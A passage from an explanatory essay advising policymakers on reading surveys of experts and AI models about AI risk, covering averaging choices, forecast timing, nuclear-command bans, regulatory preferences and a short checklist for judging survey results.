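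The choice of average can matter as much as the choice of experts. The 1,321 researchers who answered ESPAI's general question about extinction gave a median answer of 5%, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives their mean as 16.2%. The median describes a typical researcher. If every answer is equally credible, the mean is the natural choice for the formula above, because an answer of 80% should then raise the result more than an answer of 6%. Officials who distrust the very high answers have a reason to use a lower figure, but they should state it.

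Surveying AI models costs less than surveying experts and avoids the problem of people ignoring invitations. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models, most of which named loss of control as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. But the models learned from what people have written, probably including reports of these same surveys, so their answers are hardly separate evidence.

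**When a threshold may be crossed.** Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The median date is a poor guide to when to act. A government that needs three years to build a testing centre should look at the earliest date that experts take seriously, such as the year by which they see a 10% chance. IST asked for the 10%, 50% and 90% years, but its press release left out the first, which matters most for preparation, and gave only the other two, 2032 and 2040. The early end deserves extra weight because forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly underestimated the pace of progress in recent years.

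A legislator could also reuse the resolution criteria of a well-written forecasting question as the trigger for a rule. The government would then need somebody to watch for the event, but not a forecast of its date. This works for a test score or a type of cyberattack. It works less well when a company can meet the criteria without posing the danger, or pose the danger without meeting them.

Choosing which measure to adopt may not require probabilities at all. In IST's survey, 96% agreed that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89% that AI should not control nuclear command systems by itself. The middle half of the same respondents' estimates of the chance of losing control of AI ranged from 15% to 75%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that the more urgent question may be which actions to forbid whatever the odds, and these results support that view. In July 2026, the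 Senate Armed Services Committee approved a similar ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons. IST published its results in September, so the committee can't have relied on them.

Most measures are harder to agree on. The summary page for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 93% of the respondents who took the cybersecurity section want some regulatory standard. But 36% prefer a mixture of federal and sector rules, 31% separate standards for each sector, and 26% federal requirements that apply to all sectors. The section had 42 respondents, so about 15 people supported the leading option. A legislator can learn from these results that respondents would welcome some law, but not which one. A bigger survey would probably give the same split with a smaller margin of error. It would be more useful to bring a dozen of these people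 together to write out the three options in full, and then ask a wider group to estimate the effect of each.

Researchers have barely begun to ask for such effects. Saeri and colleagues asked for estimates of risk with and without "pragmatic" measures, but didn't specify the measures. In its ninth LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for estimates of several risks under different scenarios of AI progress, to estimate how much of the risk comes from rapid progress. The same design could compare a world with a particular law and a world without it. Respondents would have to imagine the law passing for no special reason, rather than after an accident.

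### Checks for a policymaker

A policymaker who has ten minutes with a survey result can do most of the following without any statistics.

- Read the question as respondents saw it, and compare it with the headline. If the organisers haven't published it, give the result little weight.
- Find out whether a percentage is a share of people or a probability that people gave.
- Count the people behind the figure, not behind the whole survey, and look for how many the organisers invited and where they got the names.
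- Ask what somebody with the opposite view would have done with the invitation.
- Imagine two experts who expect exactly the same future, and check whether the question would get the same answer from both.
- Look up the day the survey closed and what has happened since.
- Divide the number by ten, then multiply it by ten. If the decision stays the same, the dispute over the exact figure can wait.
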